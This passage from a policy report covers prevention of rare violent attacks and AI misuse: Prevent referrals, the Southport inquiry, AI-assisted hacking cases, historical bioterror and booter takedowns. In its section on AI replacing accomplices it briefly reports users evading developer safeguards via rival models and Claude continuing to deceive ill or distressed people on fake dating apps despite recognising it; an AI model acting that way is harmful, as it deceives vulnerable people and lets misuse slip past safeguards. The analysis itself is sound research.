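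(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/0.8) ÷ (ln 0.8)² ≈ 354

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The second bracket accounts for random variation in both groups, and the final term reflects the size of the effect. The regions with the programme would have about 283 attacks over the same period.

The study would take about 35 years if the regions without the programme had ten attacks a year, and more than 350 if they had one. Detecting a programme that halved attacks would require only about 49 attacks in the comparison regions, or about five years at ten a year. Copycat attacks would lengthen all these times, because clusters of attacks make the yearly totals more erratic.

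Shootings are far more common. The 28 New York precincts with violence interrupters had an average of 43 shootings a year each, so together they would have 354 in under four months.

Assigning people instead of regions wouldn't solve the problem. Even if one in every 1,000 people adopted by Channel would carry out an attack without help, which is probably a large overestimate, a trial would need 354,000 people in each group to detect a 20 percent reduction in attacks. At the rate of adoption in the year to March 2025, recruiting both groups would take about 480 years.

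Researchers therefore have to use substitute outcomes that are more common than attacks and that they hope will change as attacks do. They might record whether participants acquire weapons, stay in contact with an extremist group or still say that violence is justified. Such measures can show within a few years that a programme is not changing what it is supposed to change.

A substitute measure can improve while the risk of violence stays the same. A participant may learn what his mentor wants to hear, as Ali apparently did, or leave an extremist group and carry on planning alone. Arrests are especially hard to interpret, because a good programme might increase them by uncovering plots. Attempts to get a weapon are a better substitute than attitudes because they are closer to an attack, but they are rarer and easier to hide.

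Evaluators can also measure how well the system handles cases, for example whether someone checks on a person after a referral closes. These measures would not prove that the system prevents violence, but they could reveal a dangerous gap before anyone is hurt.

### Who knows beforehand

Case management can work only if someone notices the danger and reports it. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Gill, Horgan and Deckert studied 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone or in pairs. In 64 percent of cases, the person had told family or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism, and in 82 percent, other people knew about the grievance behind the plan.

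Leakage was also common among American mass shooters. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, by the FBI researchers Silver, Simons and Craun (2018), found that 56 percent of 63 people who attacked between 2000 and 2013 had disclosed their intent to someone else.

These figures measure how often attackers talk about their plans, not how often people who talk about violence go on to attack. The latter proportion is likely to be tiny, because angry people make many threats they never carry out. The terrorism sample also includes foiled plots, some of which police may have discovered because the plotter talked. That would make leakage look more common than it is.

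People who notice something worrying often do not tell the police. In 83 percent of the FBI cases, someone raised their concern with the future shooter directly. At least one person did nothing in 54 percent of cases, and someone told the police in only 41 percent. These categories overlap because several people noticed something in most cases. In Britain, friends and family made only 2 percent of Prevent referrals in 2023–24. The following year, their referrals fell by 7 percent while total referrals rose by 27 percent.

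People who do not report extremism may still be concerned about it. For *Community Reporting Thresholds* (2017), Thomas, Grossman and colleagues interviewed people in Britain about how they would respond if someone close to them became involved in violent extremism. Many said they would first try to deal with it themselves or within the family. They worried about what the authorities might do to the person, and about damaging the relationship. A Prevent referral does not create a criminal record, but that may not be much reassurance to a parent who has to send it to the police.

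### The Southport attack

On 29 July 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and injured many other people. Police later found ricin, a lethal poison made from castor beans, under his bed. He had no clear ideology, and the court did not sentence him as a terrorist. Schools, the police and his parents had all seen signs of danger, and his school had referred him to Prevent three times.

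The Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026) traces the warnings back to October 2019, when Rudakubana was 13. He contacted Childline, a telephone and online service for children, and said he wanted to kill another pupil. Childline alerted the authorities, and police visited him that night. He told them he had taken a knife to school about ten times and would have used it if the bullying he complained of had gone far enough. His school expelled him. He said he had carried the knife "to use it" when the deputy head of his new school asked him about it.

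The new school sent its first referral to Prevent on 5 December 2019, after he had looked up school shootings in class. Six days later he went back to his old school with a modified hockey stick and a kitchen knife, looking for the boy he wanted to kill. Staff chased him, and he hit another pupil with the stick.

Prevent officers visited him at home in January 2020. They recognised that he was extremely vulnerable but closed the case at the end of the month because they saw no terrorism concern. Anderson concluded that they should have sent the referral on for information-gathering, as an earlier police assessor had recommended. The school referred him again in February 2021 over social media posts about the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, and in April over his interest in a terrorist attack at London Bridge. Officers closed each referral within about two weeks.

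They treated the later referrals too much as separate incidents. An official review found that officers had not looked closely enough at the accumulating risk, including his history of violence, according to a minister's summary reported by Gold Radio. It concluded that Channel should have taken the case. Even at the time, the lack of an ideology did not disqualify him. In June 2019, six months before the first referral, the heads of Prevent at the Home Office and in counter-terrorism policing had asked panels to consider an obsession with massacres as a possible warning sign.

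Later in 2021 Rudakubana downloaded a document containing an al-Qaeda training manual. In January 2022 he ordered castor beans and laboratory equipment online and had some parcels sent to a neighbour's address. The neighbour complained to Rudakubana's father, who learned that his son had placed the orders but did not press him about it. An expert later concluded that the beans could have yielded enough ricin to kill many people in certain circumstances.

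The clearest missed chance came on 17 March 2022, when his father reported him missing and police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone, and he mentioned making poison. The two officers who dealt with him were still in their probationary period and knew little about his past, and they took him home without arresting him. Sir Adrian Fulford, the retired judge who chaired the inquiry, concluded that officers who understood his history would have arrested him. They would then probably have searched the house and found the castor beans and the manual.

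His records did not help the people who dealt with him next. That month his school sent its files, including details of the knife incident, to the school he was about to join, but nobody there opened the main report until after the attack. In February 2024, when he had already bought three machetes online, a mental-health worker reviewing his case entered "none" under risks to others.

His parents had a final chance to raise the alarm a week before the attack. On 22 July 2024 his father believed his son had a knife in his bag and persuaded a taxi driver not to take him to his old school. The parents then cleaned their son's room and saw some of the weapons and the materials he had used to make ricin, though they did not recognise the poison. They told no one in authority. Fulford found that they wanted to keep their son out of care or custody, and that he would "undoubtedly" have been arrested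 if they had reported what they knew.

Fulford's most important conclusion was that no organisation had taken responsibility for the danger Rudakubana posed. Agencies assessed him, referred him to one another and closed their files. Fulford thought suitable arrangements from December 2019 would very probably have prevented the attack, even if his parents had still stayed silent. It is less certain that Channel alone would have stopped him. He had already refused or avoided much of the help other services offered, and his father often obstructed their work.

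The Southport attack also revived an argument about whom Prevent is for. A 2023 review by William Shawcross had criticised it for spending effort on people with mixed or unclear ideologies, who he said had not carried out any terrorist attacks in Britain. Anderson disagreed and recommended that Prevent continue to accept people who are fascinated by extreme violence but have no fixed ideology. This could catch more people like Rudakubana, but it would also bring in many who pose no threat. Referrals with no ideology already made up 56 percent of the total in the year to March 2025, and panels adopted only 7 percent of them.

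Rudakubana had told Childline, two schools and the police that he was willing to use a knife, so discovering that he was dangerous did not require inspecting the whole population's messages. But those warnings did not reveal the ricin, and Fulford criticised the agencies for showing so little interest in what Rudakubana did online. Fulford asked the inquiry's second phase to consider powers to monitor or restrict internet access for young people who pose a high risk to others, which would be targeted surveillance.

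He also asked it to consider making a single agency responsible for such cases. According to the Police Foundation's *The Southport Inquiry* (2026), the Home Secretary announced a taskforce on the problem in July 2026, a year after receiving a recommendation to create one.

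## How does small-group AI misuse differ from street violence?

Rudakubana's parents, schools and local police all had reason to worry about him, but someone who misuses AI may have nobody nearby in that position. AI-enabled hacking resembles street violence in that the same people offend repeatedly, so someone could approach them between offences. Biological attacks are so rare, and the known attackers so unlike one another, that methods for preventing street violence are much harder to apply.

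### Who misuses AI

Most of the evidence comes from police announcements and from AI developers, which investigate and ban users. Neither source is representative, because police rarely learn of an intrusion unless the victim reports it, and developers see only their own customers and tend to publish their most striking cases.

In October 2026, police in Seoul said they had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million records from more than 90 hospitals, private academies and businesses, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). 박 (2026) reported in ZDNet Korea's *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* that the thefts began in September 2025, when the alleged ringleader searched for weak websites with tools he operated himself. In late August 2026 he began to rely on AI, combining a coding agent with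 Artex, a free program that tests computer systems for weaknesses on its own. The group broke into 60 of the organizations in the next 40 days or so, about 45 a month, up from two or three a month before.

The extra break-ins earned almost nothing. The group demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, but only one paid, about $230. The ringleader was also experienced. He had taught himself to hack, then spent three years testing clients' defences for a security company. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

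Some people now use AI to run large hacking campaigns alone. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist used AI agents to study the targets and Claude to develop the tools for breaking in. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, then built a website where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* reports that an extortionist whom Anthropic exposed in 2025 had targeted at least 17 organisations, some of them in healthcare and the emergency services.

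Several Japanese cases involve teenagers. In December 2025, Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old over a January 2025 attack on a chain of internet cafes. Adnkronos' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he allegedly obtained about 7.25 million sets of membership data with a program he had written using ChatGPT, and told investigators that finding weaknesses was fun. Police later arrested an 18-year-old over the same attack. He had been programming since primary school and had once come third in a cybersecurity competition, according to Adnkronos' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026).

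Fraud groups often look more like companies. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI described a romance scam, very likely based in Cambodia, that had a reception team, supervisors and daily progress reports, and was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Anthropic found a Chinese studio whose AI personas had talked to at least 25,000 people on fake dating apps in two weeks, but the studio still hired real people for video calls. OpenAI doubted that AI-written content determined how well such operations did, because paid adverts and popular accounts seemed to matter more.

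Technical skill is becoming a poor guide to which users are dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each score combined the user's apparent threat, the help the model gave and the possible damage. A user's technical skill accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second, although better detection may explain some of the increase. The scores measure how worrying a user's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded.

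### What current models add

In the attacks Anthropic documented, AI mainly saved labour, while people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from them. Most of the weaknesses were familiar, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. But one criminal group went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Tests show that the strongest models can do more than these cases suggest. Guru and colleagues wrote that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws nearly as well as the most skilled human researchers. None of the cyberattacks in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved a model of that class.

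The evidence on biology comes almost entirely from tests. Anthropic's evaluations in 2025 showed that its models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous research. By September 2026, the company could no longer give that assurance about its current models, and it had restricted what the newest ones would answer. Failing to rule out meaningful help does not show that a model provides it, and even expert advice from a model does not supply a laboratory or practice in using one.

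Anthropic also published five cases of worrying biological research by its users. The users were all working scientists, several in state-supported programmes, and the company did not claim that any of them intended harm. These cases show that scientists will evade a developer's controls to get help with sensitive work. None involved an attack or a small group known to be planning one.

### Three biological attackers

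Non-state groups have often tried to use biological weapons but had limited success because the agents are hard to make and handle, according to a think-tank report quoted in Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* The best-known attackers had little in common.

In autumn 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella. They made 751 people ill but killed nobody. They were testing a way to keep voters at home so that their own candidates could win a county election. About a dozen people took part in the plot, and a nurse who ran the commune's medical services oversaw the laboratory work.

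Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that expected an apocalypse, had thousands of members, a great deal of money and a trained virologist. Its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s are not known to have harmed anyone, partly because its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. In 1995 the group killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon.

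The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked with anthrax for years at an army biodefence laboratory, had sent them alone, perhaps to revive support for an anthrax vaccine. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested that conclusion.

Any profile broad enough to fit a nurse in a commune, a cult's virologist and a government scientist would also fit a great many harmless people. AI would probably have added least to what Ivins, the government scientist, could already do. It might have helped Aum, the cult, more, because the group had money and intent but made serious technical mistakes. This is conjecture, since Aum's experts might have ignored or misapplied good advice.

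### How the settings compare

| | Street shootings | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Hundreds a year in some cities | Hundreds of offenders a year at one AI developer | A handful of known attacks in decades |
| Repeat offending | Common, especially in feuds | Very common, with dozens of targets per offender in some cases | Several attempts by some attackers, often unnoticed |
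| Retaliation | A frequent motive | Not the motive in the cases above | No cycle of revenge in the three cases above |
| Shared place | A few streets | A chat group or forum, if any | A laboratory or commune, if any |
| Visibility to peers | Often high | Sometimes high online, but under false names | Mostly limited to accomplices and colleagues |
| Ease of attribution | Police often know which group was responsible | Slow and uncertain | Can take years |
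| Harm from one failure | Usually one victim or a few | From nuisance to millions of stolen records | From nobody hurt to, potentially, thousands dead |

Cyber offences are frequent enough for researchers to measure whether prevention works. Repeat offending also gives the authorities a chance to warn a person after a minor offence, as police in Britain and the Netherlands do with some young hackers. They may have little time to do so, though, when a group breaks into 60 organisations in 40 days. Biological attacks are too rare to offer either advantage. An interrupter could work for a lifetime without meeting a potential attacker, and officials issuing a warning would have no recent case to point to. Prevention through norms depends less on how often attacks occur, because a laboratory can teach its staff what to report even if nobody there ever plans one.

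Violence interrupters usually settle quarrels, but many hackers have no quarrel with their victims. In November 2025, a 15-year-old in Japan allegedly used a program written with ChatGPT's help to cancel 46,812 accounts on a video service. He told police he had no grudge against the company, according to *15歲少年駭入萬代頻道！用ChatGPT攻擊...4.6萬會員遭強制退會* (楊, 2026). A mediator could still talk to such a boy about what he was risking, but stopping him would not prevent a revenge attack, as stopping a gang shooting might. Unlike a gang member, he can also quit without exposing himself to armed enemies, so a warning or a new norm does not have to overcome fear for his safety.

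The lack of a shared place matters most to interrupters, who hear about trouble because they walk the same few streets every day. Online, the nearest equivalent is probably a trusted moderator or an older hacker in the same chat group. They could reach members in many cities at once, but anyone who disliked their advice could move to another group within minutes. Focused deterrence has a similar problem, because officials can't easily summon the members of an anonymous chat group to a courthouse. A university or company laboratory is a better setting for prevention, since colleagues meet every day and managers know everyone's name.

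Peers can discourage only the misuse they know about. In early 2025, Japanese police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 who had allegedly used a program made with ChatGPT to fraudulently obtain mobile phone contracts and sold at least 2,500 of them, according to VnExpress' *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025). The games site Automaton reported that one of the boys told investigators they had boasted about it on social media. Their audience could have objected or admired them, and a friend who knows only a boy's screen name can't call his parents.

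Attribution is the biggest obstacle to focused deterrence. Only 15 of the roughly 90 victims in the South Korean case went to the police. The investigation began when one of them filed a complaint in June 2026, nine months after the first thefts. Police caught five accomplices between July and September, but the surge in break-ins began in the same months. Either the ringleader did not know about the arrests or they did not deter him. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that, after a separate series of AI-assisted attacks on at least five South Korean lenders, police could not tell whether the attacker was one person or an organised group.

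AI can make attribution harder. Investigators used to infer from a sophisticated attack that a state or a large group was behind it, but Anthropic no longer considers that inference reliable. The French-speaking activist also used stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

Biological attacks can be even harder to attribute, because an outbreak may look natural. Health investigators in The Dalles at first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the truth began to emerge only a year later, when Rajneesh publicly accused his former aides. The anthrax letters were obviously an attack, but the FBI spent years investigating the wrong scientist.

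A prevention method has to be more reliable when a single failure can do more harm. Suppose a method stops one attack in five, which is close to some estimates for New York's violence interrupters. In a city with 500 shootings a year, it would prevent 100. It would also save an average of 2,000 lives for every attack that would otherwise have killed 10,000 people. But four out of five of those attacks would still happen, so no government could rely on the method as its main protection.

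### Does misuse spread through online groups?

Tools spread from person to person. The 17-year-old's program in the internet cafe case circulated in a group chat on social media, and authorities believe that others, including a boy then in his last year of primary school, may have used it in the attack. Artex appeared in both the South Korean extortion case and the attacks on the lenders. Anthropic also found that groups with no known connection to one another had the same free attack software.

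The idea that the desire to attack spreads in the same way is conjecture. The boys may have influenced each other, or they may have joined the chat because they already enjoyed breaking into systems. Shalizi and Thomas described this problem of homophily. The 18-year-old's long interest in programming fits either explanation. Attacks could also rise in many places at once simply because someone released a powerful free tool, much as gunfire in Washington rose around New Year.

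The role of status is also uncertain. Some young offenders boast, which shows that they want admiration, but not that admiration led them to offend or that their audience copied them. To learn more, researchers could follow members of several chat groups before and after a tool appeared in some of them, and compare members who received it with similar people who did not. They would need access to the groups' messages, or members willing to report honestly what they did.

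The distinction affects what prevention could achieve. If only tools spread, persuading one skilled teenager not to share his program might stop several less skilled ones, while dissuading someone who only uses it would stop only him. If enthusiasm spreads too, dissuading an admired member could matter even if he had never written any code. Neither possibility has much bearing on biological attacks so far, because none of the three historical attackers is known to have got the idea of attacking from online peers.

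### When AI replaces accomplices

People who need help with a crime have to tell someone about it. Each person they tell may notice how serious the plan is, try to talk them out of it, or report it. If each accomplice has a probability p of warning someone, and n accomplices decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each accomplice independently has a 10 percent chance of exposing a plot, a plot with six accomplices has a 47 percent chance of exposure. If AI does the work of five of them, the chance falls to 10 percent, and if it replaces all six, the plot can no longer be exposed through an accomplice. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the true chance that an accomplice will expose a plot.

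Some of this substitution has already happened. Anthropic judged that campaigns like the French-speaking activist's would previously have needed a team. Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reports that police allege a chatbot helped the man write code for the breach and gave him "coaching". Without the chatbot, he might have asked on a forum, where someone could have questioned what he was doing.

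AI models, like human accomplices, can refuse harmful requests, and developers train them to do so. But a person who refuses still knows about the plan, and finding a replacement takes time and creates another witness. One platform that Anthropic investigated used a rival model for biology questions that Claude would refuse. On the fake dating apps, Claude sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was deceiving someone who was seriously ill or distressed, but stayed in character.

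However, human accomplices were never a dependable safeguard. About a dozen Rajneeshees took part in the salmonella plot, and none prevented it. Aum's leaders had a member murdered in 1989 after he tried to leave, which gave the others a strong reason to stay silent. Accomplices in groups like these do not decide independently, so adding more raises the chance of a warning by less than the formula implies. If the Justice Department was right, Ivins had no accomplices.

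An attacker who no longer needs accomplices may still talk to friends and relatives. Most of the lone terrorists whom Gill and colleagues studied had told family or friends what they intended. A chatbot that writes code does not remove the urge to confide in someone, though the attacker might confide in the chatbot instead. In HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention*, Michael Varga warned that long conversations with an agreeable AI could strengthen a person's grievance without any recruiter or cell for the authorities to discover. He gave no data on how often this happens, and he developed a commercial system for detecting such manipulation.

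When someone confides in a chatbot, the company that runs it may be the only outsider able to notice, and it must then decide whether to tell anyone. OpenAI faced this choice before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model without the developer's involvement, so there may be no company able to notice.

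## Has offender prevention reduced cybercrime?

Police have tried to prevent cybercrime by closing websites that sell attacks, advertising to people who search for them, and warning young offenders in person. Most of the evidence concerns booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which overload a target with traffic. Closing many booters at once seems to have reduced attacks for six to ten weeks. British police adverts may have kept the number of attacks from rising for a longer period, but similar adverts in six other countries had no consistent effect. There is much less evidence on whether personal warnings work.

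Booters have provided the closest thing so far to a test of offender prevention online. Unlike terrorist attacks, booter attacks are common enough for researchers to compare their numbers from week to week.

### Why booters attract beginners

Using a booter takes very little skill. The customer opens an account, pays, and chooses a target. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) puts the price at a few dollars, or about $20 for a month of unlimited attacks. An attack usually lasts five to ten minutes and can knock a home connection or an unprotected website offline, though rarely a major site. Teenagers have used booters to disrupt online school exams and to throw opponents out of video games, and some customers go on to run booters themselves.

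Many customers wrongly believe using booters is legal, partly because these services are marketed as tools for testing a server's strength. Few make much effort to hide. When Vu and colleagues recorded visits to booter sites that police had seized, only about 2 percent of sessions came through a public proxy or similar service that conceals the visitor's IP address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor.

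Police think most users are minors and generally prefer to warn them rather than prosecute. They also worry that buying attacks can be a first step towards more serious crime.

### Seizures, arrests and sentences

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used decoy servers to measure the effect of police action. In one common type of attack, a booter sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers flood the victim with much larger replies. The decoys imitate such servers and record the victims' addresses. The researchers also collected the running totals of attacks that many booters publish to attract customers.

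They modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 with negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary a lot. In simplified form:

ln(expected attacks) = constant + trend × week + month effect + event effect

Attacks were growing by about 1 percent a week. For the FBI's seizures in December 2018, the event effect was −0.393. Attacks were therefore e^−0.393, or 0.68, times what the trend and season would predict, a fall of 32 percent. Five events had statistically significant effects:

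| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter market | 30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017: a court sentences a man over the booter vDOS | 24% | 3 weeks |
| April 2018: police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators | 21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018: a court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai, among other actions | 40% | 8 weeks |
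| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks |

The longest fall came after a forum's owner, who had spoken to an FBI agent by phone, closed the section where sellers advertised and users compared booters and encouraged one another. A private moderator may have achieved as much as a large police operation, at least for a while, but police in 13 countries also arrested 34 booter users during those 13 weeks, and the study could not separate the two effects.

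The effect of arresting operators is also hard to isolate, because arrests often coincided with seizures. Collier and colleagues left open whether a seizure works as well without arrests. Sentencing had no consistent effect. The largest of the five falls, in October 2018, coincided with a sentencing, but three other sentencings, in April 2017 and in March and April 2018, coincided with no significant fall.

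The method can easily give the police too much credit. The researchers first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level, then matched them to events. There were more than a dozen police actions and court cases in less than three years, so some drops would occur near one of them by chance. Collier and colleagues acknowledged that unknown factors could have caused the drops.

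Differences between countries make at least some of the links more believable. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but rose by 146 percent in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation. Collier and colleagues thought users were taking revenge, which would mean that seizures can provoke attacks as well as prevent them.

### Search adverts

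From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid Google to show adverts to people in the UK who searched for booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The NCA didn't need a list of suspects to run them, and they cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

Attacks on British targets stopped growing at about the same time. In 2017, the slope of the trend was 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign, it dropped to −0.1 for the UK but rose to 6.8 for the United States, where the adverts did not appear. British attacks stayed flat until August 2018, then grew again. Collier and colleagues inferred that the adverts had deterred new users, since existing customers would probably have continued.

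This is a promising result, but it comes from one campaign in one country. A British court had also sentenced the vDOS offender just before the campaign, and police were visiting some suspected users at home, both of which may have contributed to the result. The campaign was also small. Google showed the adverts about 12,700 times in January 2018, and people clicked on them 517 times. A warning can work on someone who doesn't click, but it would have to be unusually persuasive for so few views to stop the growth in a whole country's attacks.

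*The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) tested whether the result would hold elsewhere. It studied seven advertising campaigns in 2021 and 2022 across the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. Searches such as "how to ddos" triggered the adverts, which linked to a police page about the law, the harm to victims and legal careers in cybersecurity. Some adverts threatened punishment, while others appealed to norms by asking whether readers wanted to ruin their friends' games.

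The study compared attacks on each country that ran a campaign with attacks on similar European countries that did not, using the same network of decoys as the British study. Attacks fell by 36 percent in Portugal but rose by 30 percent during the second Dutch campaign. The other five estimates ranged from a fall of 27 percent to a rise of 14 percent, and none was statistically significant.

The two significant results may be due to chance. If none of the campaigns had any effect, seven independent tests would still have a 30 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. The week-by-week estimates for Portugal were also less clear than the overall figure.

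These estimates are too imprecise to show that adverts fail. Finland's estimate was a rise of 14 percent, but its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 40 percent to more than a doubling. Attacks from abroad make any effect even harder to detect. In leaked records from one booter, 48 percent of attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands. If that is typical, adverts that stopped a fifth of domestic attacks would reduce the total by only about 10 percent, which most of these comparisons could not detect.

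Moneva and Leukfeldt suggested that Britain's home visits, alone or combined with the adverts, might explain the difference. They also thought the British finding might not be robust. Both explanations are plausible. The British comparison relied mainly on one other country, so the erratic swings in attacks that made the later estimates uncertain could have affected it too.

### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

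On 14 December 2022, the FBI began seizing 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. A second wave on 5 May 2023 took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had lost a domain in the first wave. Cambridge researchers had helped the police choose targets by testing and ranking booters every week. Some of these researchers also worked on the evaluation by Vu and colleagues.

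Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, typically within two days. Their operators had probably learned to prepare, and the least committed had already left.

Many customers did not follow the booters to their new addresses. The seized sites had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Two weeks after the first wave, the replacement sites were getting about 5,000 a day. The second wave cut visits to the replacements by another 70 percent, but traffic recovered within two weeks.

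Attacks recovered much faster than the booters' traffic. Vu and colleagues estimated that the first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, with a statistically significant fall in all four of their datasets. Three of the datasets isolated the type of attack most associated with booters, and attacks of that type also fell significantly in all three. The effect lasted at most about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect in any dataset. New booters may have replaced the old ones, or customers may have found other ways to attack. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves.

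Even the first wave's effect may be smaller than it looks, because attacks often fall around Christmas. Vu and colleagues estimated a separate effect for Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. In two of the four datasets, that effect was about as large as the first wave's. In one of these, from the decoy servers Collier and colleagues had used, attacks fell by an estimated 37 percent at Christmas 2021 and 39 percent after the takedown. The other two datasets showed no significant fall at Christmas 2021, so the holiday is unlikely to explain the whole fall after the takedown. Vu and colleagues treated their estimate as an upper limit on the takedown's effect.

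A six-week reduction can still be useful. Police often schedule takedowns just before the school holidays, when attacks on gamers usually increase. But if takedowns must be repeated every couple of months to keep attacks down, they are closer to routine enforcement than to stopping an epidemic.

### Fake booters and the fear of being caught

The NCA also set up fake booter sites before the first wave, expecting displaced customers to look for alternatives. People who tried to register saw a warning instead of a list of attacks, and officers visited a few of them at home. In March 2023 the agency announced that it had been running such sites, so that users would wonder whether any booter was real.

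The fake sites received 7,001 visits over about two months. On the busiest day they had 1,234, roughly a third as many as all the seized and replacement sites from the first wave combined. Interest faded within about a week of the peak. The police could therefore reach people who were looking for an attack, but these figures don't measure what those people did next.

Distrust may have lasted longer than the visits. Vu and colleagues read posts on HackForums and found more fear of arrest than five years earlier, when users had mostly mocked the ability of British police. The belief that booters were legal had also become much less common. One user warned others to avoid fake sites but predicted that the criminals would keep making plenty of money. Two operators said they were quitting, and one offered his services as a programmer.

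Few posts were relevant, and people who wanted to keep using booters had good reason to stop discussing them in public. HackForums had also shifted towards fraud and get-rich-quick schemes, so its members were no longer typical booter customers. Still, a change in beliefs about the law is the kind of effect that adverts and warnings should produce, and it could last after attack numbers recover.

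### Letters, visits and second chances

Police can warn people directly if they can identify them, often from a booter's seized or leaked customer database. In 2015, British police arrested six people who had bought attacks from a booter called LizardStresser and visited about 50 others who had only registered. Registering was not a crime in the UK, so the visits could reach people before they had done anything illegal.

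This resembles focused deterrence without the group pressure that Boston relied on. A teenager who bought an attack at home may have no partners to restrain him, but his parents might after an officer visits.

The Dutch police combined several responses in June 2025, after an international operation had shut down Cracked.io, a forum where people traded hacking tools and stolen data. The police's *Police Identify Users on Internationally Suspected Cyber Platform* reports that investigators identified 126 Dutch users, who were 20 years old on average, the youngest being 11. The police sent many of them a personal letter or email, held "stop" conversations with about 20, and prepared criminal cases against eight. They warned users about the harm to victims and about how a criminal record could make it hard to get a mortgage or a certificate of good conduct. They also offered help to young people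 who needed it.

Warnings have since reached far more people. In April 2026, police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 emails and letters to suspected booter users, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). They also arrested four people and took down 53 domains. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* reports that American agencies and the Dutch police launched a new round of search adverts at the same time.

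Attack counts can't yet show what these warnings achieved. *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the security company Link11 recorded 42 percent fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026, but more than half of that period came before the April operation. The remaining attacks also reached new highs in intensity, so harm may have fallen less than the number of attacks.

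The booter market survived. In September 2026 the Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, a booter that had already lost a domain in 2022. Security experts said it had more than 550,000 users (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). Some may be duplicate or abandoned accounts, but this one site's total is seven times the number of warnings police sent in April.

Many teenagers who buy an attack would probably lose interest without any warning, but large warning campaigns would be fairly easy to test. Police could choose at random which identified users to warn first, then check how many from each group appeared in the next customer database they seized. Suppose that 10 percent of unwarned users would appear again and that a warning reduced this to 8 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate, the number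 needed in each group would be about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,200

The two groups together would be less than a tenth of the people warned in April 2026. Delaying a letter to a booter customer by a few months is also easier to justify than withholding help from a possible terrorist. The main weakness is that some warned users would return under a new email address and appear to have stopped.

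Britain's Cyber Choices programme, which the NCA runs, teaches people which online activities are illegal and points them to legal ways to use their skills. Moneva and Leukfeldt described it as using adverts, sometimes combined with home visits and workshops for people who had bought cybercrime tools or services. If the flat British trend in 2018 was a real effect, these other activities may have caused part of it, although it is usually attributed to the adverts.

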